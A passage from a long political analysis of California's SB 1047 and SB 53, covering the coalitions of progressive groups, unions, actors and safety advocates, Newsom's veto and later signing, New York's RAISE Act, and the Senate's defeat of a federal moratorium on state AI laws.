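
Economic Security California Action was worried about market power. It told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. They also owned businesses that supplied or used these, so they could offer some competitors better deals than others. The April version of the bill addressed this by requiring frontier developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. It also proposed CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The committee's analysis cited Washington Post figures on the gap CalCompute was supposed to narrow. Meta was planning to acquire 350,000 of the specialized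 chips used for AI, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

Alexander writes that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the progressive group's wish list with the safety advocates' own. He seems to be guessing about the details, but the bill's contents fit his account. The deal had little downside for the safety advocates, because hardly anyone opposed CalCompute. Even the Chamber of Progress praised it in a letter opposing the bill. In return, the safety advocates got a partner that could support the bill without believing that AI might kill large numbers of people.

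The partners also came to sound alike. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, told the committee that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework" and warned that CalCompute could fall under the companies' influence if it relied on their donations. When the bill passed, Teri Olle of Economic Security California said in a California State Senate press release that the whole bill was a way to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power." Opponents were arguing at the time that the bill would entrench those same companies, but Economic Security California, whose main complaint was concentration, evidently didn't believe them.

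### Which unions took a position

Between the April hearing and the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on June 18, the bill gained its most important labor supporter, the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). It was the only union among the 39 supporters listed in the Assembly's June analysis. The Latino Community Foundation had also joined. The Iron Workers were not listed, but this does not mean they had dropped their support, since these lists show who wrote to a particular committee.

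Neither list includes the state labor federation, the Teamsters, the Writers Guild or the big teachers' and nurses' unions. No union appears among the opponents either. Most of organized labor apparently did not see SB 1047 as its concern while the bill was in committee.

After the veto, the sponsors named five labor organizations as supporters in a statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum: SEIU, the Iron Workers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The last three are not on either committee's list, so they probably joined late. The federation represents many unions, but its endorsement does not show that each of them worked for the bill.

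According to the same statement, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September. SEIU had nearly two million members, the National Organization for Women about 500,000 and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000. The calls equaled less than 0.2 percent of that combined membership, though many members lived outside California. The groups' leaders publicly backed the bill, but few of their members seem to have taken action themselves.

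### The September letters

In a post on X on September 10, SAG-AFTRA asked its members to support the bill. The next day, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published the union's letter to Newsom, along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. The Hollywood letter followed on September 24. The table combines the letters with what their signers or spokespeople told The Verge.

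| Group | Catastrophic harm | The group's own concerns | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, bioweapons | Deepfake pornography, stolen likenesses | An officer wanted "guardrails on Big Tech" |
| NOW | Experts' warnings about AI | Harm falling most heavily on women and other vulnerable groups | Its president saw the bill as part of holding Big Tech accountable |
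| Fund Her | A race to build "independent thinking AI" | Social media's harm to children | Its president accused executives of "skimping on AI safety" |
| Hollywood figures | Bioweapons, cyberattacks | The bill was "not about protecting artists" | Newsom should not favor "a few Silicon Valley giants" |

All four cited catastrophic risk, but three of them also had an older complaint. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, had already campaigned against nonconsensual deepfakes, which SB 1047 did not cover. Fund Her's Valerie McGinty wrote that it had been difficult to reverse the harm from social media and that she did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again." ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom nearly the same thing on September 17, naming social media and gun violence as threats that had caught parents off guard.

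The comparison with social media probably united these groups more than any shared forecast about AI did. Someone who thought the government had waited too long to regulate Facebook could support early rules for AI without deciding how likely an engineered plague was. The comparison also explains why the groups backed a bill that did little about their usual subjects.

These letters came too late to affect the legislature. The groups wrote only to Newsom and chose arguments that might persuade him. NOW praised his record on reproductive rights and equal pay and said it was one reason women had voted for him.

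### Why Hollywood joined

Actors had been arguing about AI since their 118-day strike in 2023, when its use was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. They won a rule that studios must get a performer's consent before making a digital replica. Jason Winston George, an actor who had helped negotiate for the union, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" in The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. Actors had started paying attention to AI because it threatened their jobs, but SB 1047 would not have protected those jobs.

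SAG-AFTRA seems to have been more selective about AI bills than Alexander believed. He thought its letter suggested that it would support almost any bill against AI, however remote from its members' concerns. But according to The Verge, the union was following 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and had never before backed one that did not directly concern its industry. Its leaders also kept campaigning for SB 1047 later in September, after Newsom had signed the two laws on digital replicas that the union had sought.

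The Hollywood letter was more explicit about catastrophe. Its signers cited the AI company employees who had written about bioweapons, and they complained that "billionaire opponents" were dismissing such concerns as "fantastical," according to Government Technology. The signers included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Jane Fonda. SAG-AFTRA's president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and 12 national board members also signed.

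The signers and their colleagues did not all share that argument. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video supporting the bill that much of the talk of a "robot uprising" was "fluff," but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. George compared the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to J. Robert Oppenheimer. Joseph Gordon-Levitt had been involved for years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time and that gave rise to many AI safety groups.

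The bill's sponsors worked to recruit celebrities. *Help spread the word!*, their campaign page, asked "creators and influencers" to record short videos and offered talking points, scripts and feedback. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers wrote the open letter and that many had read the whole bill. Both accounts are probably true. People can sincerely hold the opinions they read from a script, but when scripts are provided, many similar videos are weaker evidence of how many actors had been worrying about AI on their own.

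The signers were useful to the campaign mainly because Newsom knew them. Several had supported him in the 2021 recall election, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. "We are your supporters. We voted for you," they wrote. Ron Conway, who was lobbying against the bill, had given six times as much as Abrams just to fight the recall.

### The left-wing press

Alexander was surprised that socialist magazines covered the fight over SB 1047 so fairly. He had expected them to reject any alliance with people like himself. His main example is a passage in which Jacobin describes a conflict between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups, and concludes that it is "capitalism versus humanity."

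This is weaker evidence of a shift than it appears. Jacobin published the essay in January 2024, before Wiener had introduced the bill, and its author, Garrison Lovely, is an effective altruist as well as a socialist, as Alexander acknowledges. Lovely then wrote in favor of the bill in The Nation, under a headline calling it "a mask-off moment for the industry," and covered it for The American Prospect and The Guardian. Lovely also wrote that the bill had "scrambled conventional partisan boundaries" in The Verge's report on the September 11 letters, and wrote the Context article on how the bill was upending coalitions.

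One sympathetic reporter did much to create the impression that SB 1047 had rearranged American politics. His facts hold up, because the letters and endorsements are public. But the fact that several magazines published him mainly shows that their editors were open to the argument, not that people on the left had reached this view independently.

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, wrote that he used to regard most claims about AI as hype, partly because they often came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the products and finding that ChatGPT could play his opponent in a practice debate almost flawlessly. He criticized fellow leftists for wanting AI to be bad at things. He now feared autonomous weapons and engineered viruses, and he objected that institutions beyond the public's control were creating these risks. His magazine ran an article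 titled "Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer."

Alexander offers two explanations for the change. First, safety advocates had once worried almost entirely about a runaway superintelligence, but by 2024 they also talked about bioterrorism, war between great powers and inequality, which people on the left already cared about. Second, socialists had suspected the advocates of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise its power, and that suspicion was harder to maintain after the advocates spent a summer fighting Google, Meta and OpenAI over the bill. The second explanation is more persuasive, because a hard fight with an industry is better proof of independence from it than any statement of principles.

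### AI ethics advocates stayed cooler

People who work mainly on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance had reason to resent SB 1047. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the nonprofit news organization CalMatters that the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason." She thought legislators were too concerned with existential risk and would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination.

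AB 2930, that year's main bill against discrimination by AI, had just failed. It would have allowed fines of $25,000 per violation and originally covered housing, finance, insurance and health care. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. Hanna could reasonably complain that the legislature had let a bill about existing harms die while passing rules for hypothetical disasters.

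SB 1047 did not cause AB 2930 to fail. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on both bills, and AB 2930 also had opponents in many other industries because it applied to businesses that merely used AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had backed AB 2930, saw "gaping holes" in California's rules but called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, told the Assembly committee in June that they would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Some of these advocates were indifferent to the bill and others gave it lukewarm support, but neither committee listed any of them as an opponent.

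European officials saw SB 1047 and AB 2930 as parts of the same project. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's San Francisco office, met with the lawmakers who wrote the two bills and a third on labeling AI content, and told CalMatters that the three together would do most of what the EU's AI Act does. The EU had covered safety and discrimination in one law, and after the veto some Californians wondered whether to try the same.

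### The argument over an "unholy alliance"

After the veto, some supporters warned that the industry had just defeated the mildest bill it would ever see and that opponents of technology would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers group linked to effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors, AI ethics advocates and campaigners against disinformation.

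Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, thought an alliance between safety advocates, labor and Hollywood might work, and hoped nobody would try it. He considered safety advocates natural allies of people like himself because they were generally pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention. He warned that an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders" would turn them into "just another generic left-wing cause." He thought the actors had joined because they disliked AI, and that some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk. He proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and trying to agree on one of them.

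Ball was right about some of the actors, as Conover's video shows. But his standard was odd, because many of the bill's opponents had also joined for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, presumably including the trade group for roadwork barriers.

Alexander replied that coalitions do not require full agreement, and pointed out that the United States had fought the Nazis alongside socialists without becoming socialist. He also doubted that Ball had much to offer. Wiener had already weakened the bill, and in Alexander's view the big companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented what the bill said. He asked whether there was "some hidden group of opponents" who would accept a slightly weaker version. Until Ball identified them, he argued, safety advocates should compare the deals each side offered and take the better one. He also predicted a policy victory the following year or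 soon after.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law matched Ball's advice fairly closely, requiring transparency and protecting whistleblowers but leaving out mandatory audits. Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, based its case for the law on a report that Newsom had commissioned and that Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, had helped lead. The sponsors had sought common ground with their opponents, as Ball had hoped.

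The governor turned out to be one of the hidden opponents. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that, according to Encode, Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments. Anthropic also moved from qualified approval in 2024 to full support. Business groups still objected, as Alexander's view that concessions would not satisfy most of the industry implied, but he was wrong to suggest that further concessions would gain nothing, because the bill needed Newsom's signature more than the industry's consent.

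Ball's fear about the alliance did not come true in this case, nor did the warnings that the next bill would be harsher. The allies stayed, and SB 53 was milder than SB 1047. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, so the progressive partner remained, although the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a large coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups behind the bill, and CalMatters names SEIU among its supporters. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reported on a letter from consumer and technology watchdogs, who again argued that regulators had been too slow with social media. Yet even with this support, late amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

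Nobody wrote Wiblin's omnibus bill, and unions put their effort into SB 7, a separate bill on AI in the workplace. It would have required a human to review an automated system's decision to discipline or fire someone, and let workers see a year of the data collected about them. On October 3, 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, asked him to sign SB 7. Gonzalez (2025) stressed that the bill did not ban any technology, but Newsom vetoed it. If safety advocates and unions had combined the two bills, he would have had a reason to reject the SB 53 rules he was willing to accept.

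Gonzalez has since pressed Newsom harder. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* describes a news conference near the Capitol where she and national union leaders warned that failing to protect workers could hurt his presidential ambitions. They were concerned about employers using AI to replace or monitor staff, which are problems that union members face at work and that SB 1047 would not have solved.

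## Newsom's veto and the narrower law he signed a year later

By September 2024, the unions, investors, actors and members of Congress in the SB 1047 fight were all trying to persuade Governor Newsom, who had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill. He vetoed it on September 29. The legislature was not going to override him, because an override takes two thirds of each house, the bill had finished six votes short of that in the Assembly, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject by the same senator.

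### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

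These objections imply opposite changes to the bill, since covering dangerous small models would have broadened it and exempting harmless uses of large ones would have narrowed it. They share only the idea that the size of a training run is a poor measure of danger.

Newsom rejected parts of the opponents' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks, a view close to OpenAI's. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence.

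Newsom's point about small models had some merit. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design AI system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. That system was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. But a gap in a bill is usually a reason to add to it, and the veto left both large and small models without rules. Wiener responded that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," Legal Dive reported.

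Regulating how AI is used works better for some dangers than others. If a company adapts a general model to do paralegal work, the law can reasonably hold that company responsible for bad legal advice. Astral Codex Ten asked how this would work if al-Qaeda adapted a model for terrorism, since al-Qaeda was unlikely to comply with California's regulations. The newsletter thezvi likewise objected that the state could not enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the systems themselves. Rules on use work for hiring or lending, where a regulator can identify and fine the business using the model, but SB 1047 was mostly about users who would be breaking the law anyway.

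### Whether anyone wanted rules for small models

Astral Codex Ten mainly complained that Newsom had vetoed the bill for regulating too few small models. The blog put the number of people who wanted to reject it for that reason at "zero." Opponents had feared that the bill would reach small developers, and supporters had gladly promised that it would not.

In September 2025 three business groups, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, complained in a joint letter that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers of risky models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and called their complaint "consistent with our position in SB 1047." But the same groups had opposed SB 1047, and they also asked in the letter for lighter penalties and at least 60 days to fix violations. A group that dislikes a bill has a tactical reason to ask for a broader one, because a broader bill draws more opposition.

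Organized groups did support rules based on how AI is used. TechEquity and its allies had backed AB 2930, a bill on AI discrimination that applied regardless of a model's size, and it had just failed. But they were not asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, which dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, on their behalf.

Newsom's later decisions show that these objections mattered little to him. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its requirements depend no more on how people use a model than SB 1047's did. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the union-backed bill on automated firing and discipline, which would have regulated a high-stakes use of AI regardless of the model's size. He may have believed what he wrote in 2024, but it does not explain which bills he was willing to sign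 in 2025.

### What may have moved him

Many of the bill's supporters blamed donors. Astral Codex Ten thought Ron Conway was the most likely influence and suspected that Newsom also owed favors to Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. A few days before the veto, The Verge Today wrote that the decision might come down to "raw power politics." Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. These accounts show that opponents had access and used it, but no one has produced evidence that a donor changed Newsom's mind. The donor theory also fits badly with his decision to sign SB 53 in 2025, when some of the industry's biggest names spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. But SB 53 would cost them far less than SB 1047, so his signing it shows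 only that the industry could not stop every bill.

There is better evidence that congressional Democrats influenced Newsom, at least in how he argued for the veto. His veto message praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety," and the same words appear in a summary of Zoe Lofgren's August 7 letter to Wiener in CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). He also called AI "still in its infancy," as Lofgren had called the science of AI safety, and called the bill "well-intentioned," as Pelosi had. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but eight identical words in a row suggest that whoever drafted the message had read Lofgren's letter or something based on it. That doesn't prove she changed the outcome, since a governor who has already decided on a veto will look for respected members of his own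 party to agree with. Still, Lofgren and Pelosi made it much easier for him to reject a Democrat's bill.

Newsom's national ambitions are a weaker explanation. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, but ambition could have led him to either decision. Wealthy donors wanted a veto, while unions, actors and most Californians who answered the joint poll wanted him to sign. He could reasonably have guessed that investors would be more likely than voters to remember a bill about training thresholds four years later.

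Newsom raised the state's economy more openly than any other consideration. Near the start of his veto message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His office repeated the figure a year later in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and added that the Bay Area had attracted more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine learning startups in 2024. CalChamber publicized a study that put the average wage in California's AI-related sector at $215,968 and the sector's state income taxes for 2023 at about $1.86 billion. Those taxes were less than 2 percent of the state's income tax revenue, and California would have lost only the part paid by people who left. But the state had a large budget deficit, so Newsom had reason to think about where its next rich taxpayers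 would come from.

Concern for the industry also explains both of Newsom's decisions better than the other theories do. He seems to have wanted a law on frontier models that the leading companies could accept. In 2024, three of the four big developers told him they could not accept SB 1047, and the fourth was unsure.

### What the actors got

On September 17, 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two laws that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had sought. Under AB 2602, a contract that lets a company replace a living performer's work with a digital replica is unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically or a lawyer or union represented the performer in the negotiation. SAG-AFTRA had called the bill one of its "top legislative priorities," according to TheWrap's *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA*. AB 1836 requires the consent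 of a dead performer's estate before anyone uses a replica of the performer's voice or likeness in a film, show or recording.

The two laws fit Newsom's stated preference for regulating uses, since they apply to a replica no matter which model produced it. They also imposed few new burdens, because studios had already accepted consent rules to end the 2023 strike and companies that train large models had no new duties. SB 1047 offered no comparable benefit to any particular group, and if it prevented a disaster, nobody would know whom to credit.

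Newsom could satisfy the actors' demands about their own work by signing the replica laws and still reject SB 1047, which they supported for other reasons. In their September 24 letter, the Hollywood signers said they were "genuinely grateful" for the replica laws and asked him to sign SB 1047 as well. Signing the replica laws still reduced the political risk of a veto, because a union that has just won one of its main priorities is unlikely to break with the governor over a bill outside its industry.

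Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. They included bills addressing concerns about deceptive media, such as SB 942, on labeling and detecting AI content, and AB 2655, on election deepfakes. He responded to concerns about catastrophe with a study instead of a law.

### The expert group

West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Newsom announced the study with the veto and named Fei-Fei Li among its leaders. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. Supporters of SB 1047 expected little from the study because Li had publicly opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten compared Newsom's search for a better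 law to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer.

The supporters were too pessimistic. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risk, report serious incidents, and give outsiders a role in evaluating their models. It also recommended considering broader protection for whistleblowers, because an employee may see a company violate its own safety policy in a way that breaks no law.

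The report also changed the argument about evidence. Lofgren and Newsom had treated thin evidence as a reason to wait. The experts pointed out that AI companies hold the best information about their own models, and compared the companies to tobacco firms, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. On this view, a lack of public evidence is a reason to make companies disclose what they know. People who disagreed about the size of the danger could agree on disclosure, and Wiener built SB 53 around it.

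### How the two bills compare

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and revive CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Wiener added rules for frontier developers that July, after the experts issued their report. The table compares the text Newsom vetoed with the law he signed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty to take reasonable care; the state could sue for damages, and for penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow the company's own policy |
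| Testing | Required before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | The company chooses its own methods and must follow them; no ban on release |
| Disclosure | A redacted safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | A safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |

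The largest difference is that SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be careful. It requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it, so even a developer with a weak policy can comply. Assembly staff called this a "very light-touch approach." People injured by a model can still sue for negligence, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to sue over a catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have.

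SB 53's definitions are also narrower. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights within three days, while SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. But SB 53, unlike SB 1047, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models internally.

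Wiener made the last cuts to the bill in early September 2025 to answer its opponents. The previous version required outside audits starting in 2030, set maximum fines ten times as high, and applied its full duties to companies with more than $100 million in revenue instead of $500 million. It also protected contractors who reported dangers, including outside testers hired to attack a company's models. The final law protects only employees whose work involves safety risks.

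At least two of these choices went against the expert group's advice. The experts had emphasized independent evaluation, but the law dropped audits. They had also cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model. The law raised such a threshold. In the governor's announcement, the group's three leaders nevertheless praised SB 53 for moving toward the "trust but verify" principle in their report.

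SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic requested in July 2024 than to what the experts recommended. It meets most of the requests in the company's letter to Wiener, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, but leaves out the harsher idea that a company with a poor protocol should share the blame for a catastrophe. Anthropic told the Assembly that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." The company gave up almost nothing by supporting the law. It also had the public-spirited argument that, without a law, competition might tempt developers to weaken their voluntary promises.

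### Who voted for SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on September 12, 2025, with 14 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Matching the 59 supporters listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) to their parties gives 55 of the Assembly's 60 Democrats and four of its 20 Republicans. Democratic support rose from 74 percent on SB 1047 to 92 percent on SB 53, and Republican support rose from 12 percent to 20 percent.

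Most of the change came from Democrats who had voted no on SB 1047 in 2024 or declined to vote while present. Eight of them were still in the Assembly, and six voted for SB 53, including Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, who had all voted against SB 1047. The other two, Jasmeet Bains and Corey Jackson, did not vote for SB 53.

The four Republicans were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Dixon and Sanchez had been in the Assembly in 2024 and had not supported SB 1047. *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that Dixon, the committee's vice chair, voted yes there on September 11, while Alexandra Macedo voted no and the other two Republicans did not vote. Four was a small gain over the two Assembly Republicans who voted for SB 1047, but those two were in their final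 months in office, while these four had more than a year left in their terms and might have to defend their votes.

In the Senate, by contrast, SB 53 apparently lost its Republican support. It first passed in May by 37 to 0, and the California Legislature's floor analysis lists all ten Republicans among the ayes, but the bill then contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. After Wiener added the rules for developers, the final Senate vote was 29 to 8. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives no names, but the count fits a party-line vote in a chamber with 30 Democrats and ten Republicans, and several other bills that night passed by the same margin, including one on public financing of campaigns and one on changes of name or gender. A sponsor's press release, Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), credited the bill with bipartisan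 support, which it had in the Assembly and in the May Senate vote. Republican senators apparently supported protecting whistleblowers and funding research computers but opposed regulating companies.

### Who supported it, opposed it or stayed quiet

The Assembly's September analysis lists 56 supporters of SB 53, three of them Encode under different names. SB 1047 had 39 at the same committee in June 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the SB 53 count comes from the last week of the session, and SB 1047 had also gained supporters by the same point in its own session. But SB 53's support was also broader. The state labor federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers backed the bill from the committee stage. So did several groups that work mainly on present harms, including TechEquity's lobbying arm and Oakland Privacy, which had said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators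 amended it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, had joined by September, along with the University of California and Anthropic.

Nine business groups opposed the bill. Five opposed it outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The other four, including CalChamber and TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They had softened their tone since 2024 and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements," but still did not support it.

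OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear on either list. Companies often leave lobbying to their trade associations, and GovTech's report of a multimillion-dollar campaign suggests that some large firms were less neutral than their absence implies. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, two of SB 1047's best-known supporters, are also missing, and Musk took no public position.

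### Whether the coalition grew or the bill shrank

SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 and had more supporters, but the narrowing did more to make it law. SB 1047 had enough votes to pass and failed because Newsom vetoed it, so more supporters alone could not have saved it. He signed SB 53 after Wiener removed the parts that would have required companies to do something new and costly. The added supporters mattered mainly because they stayed after those cuts. Most had endorsed a version with audits and larger fines, and committee staff warned that some might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. There is no sign that the unions or the safety groups withdrew their support.

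The cuts did not satisfy the trade groups either, but they were enough for Newsom, and one large developer already supported the bill. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation." He had reason to compromise, since a second veto would have left California without such a law for at least another year.

New York's RAISE Act went through much the same process in six months. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text.

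Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it in the new year. Eight days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The agreed version dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Bores and Gounardes still kept more than Wiener had. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, describe their precautions "in detail," and pay for a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the agreed version, although OpenAI had told California 16 months earlier not to regulate frontier models at all.

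## Republican populists and the fight over federal preemption

The 2025 federal budget bill, as the House first approved it, contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state AI laws. If Congress had passed that version, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been unenforceable until 2035. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, and it offered no federal rules to replace the states' rules. Democrats had too few senators to stop it alone, but they got help from Republican populists, who object above all to the power that AI companies hold over ordinary people and who had been barely visible in the fight over SB 1047.

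### How the moratorium reached the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the groups that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws in May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and two colleagues argued that Congress would write a bipartisan AI law and lift the ban early, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Democrats answered that states had acted because Congress had not. The committee approved the ban 29–24 over united Democratic opposition, Inside Global Tech (2025) reported.

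On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The bill also carried Trump's tax cuts, so it is unlikely that many of the 215 voted mainly on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

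Senate rules bar provisions unrelated to the budget from bills of this kind, which can pass with a simple majority. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for federal money. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that states that regulated AI would at first have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund, but a later draft limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund. The office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the later draft still put the larger fund at risk. The condition solved the procedural problem but gave senators a financial reason to oppose the moratorium, and Axios (2025) listed the threatened internet grants among Republicans' objections.

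### The Republican revolt

Josh Hawley of Missouri promised on former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium removed from the bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) noted that with the support of most of the 47 Democrats, removing it would require only a handful of Republicans to defect. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to remove it, and Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed the letter. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among the other conservative opponents.

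State officials objected in larger numbers. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led 17 of the 27 Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium. More than 260 state legislators of both parties signed another, according to StateScoop, and 40 attorneys general had written to Congress in May. All of them would have lost power under the moratorium, as would California's legislators.

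Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a shorter ban. It would have lasted five years instead of ten, with exceptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On Monday night she withdrew from the deal. She, Cantwell and the Maine Republican Susan Collins sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 before sunrise on July 1, 2025.

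The 99–1 vote greatly overstates Republican opposition to the moratorium. CFO Dive reported that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, which means Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an AI lobbying group, told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone realized "the votes weren't there." After that, senators had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. At least five Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin) had openly resisted the moratorium or sponsored the amendment to remove it, and together with the Democrats they made 52 votes. Republican leaders in both houses had initially backed the provision, so the number of Republican senators who would have fought it on their own was probably much closer to five than to the 52 who voted to remove it.

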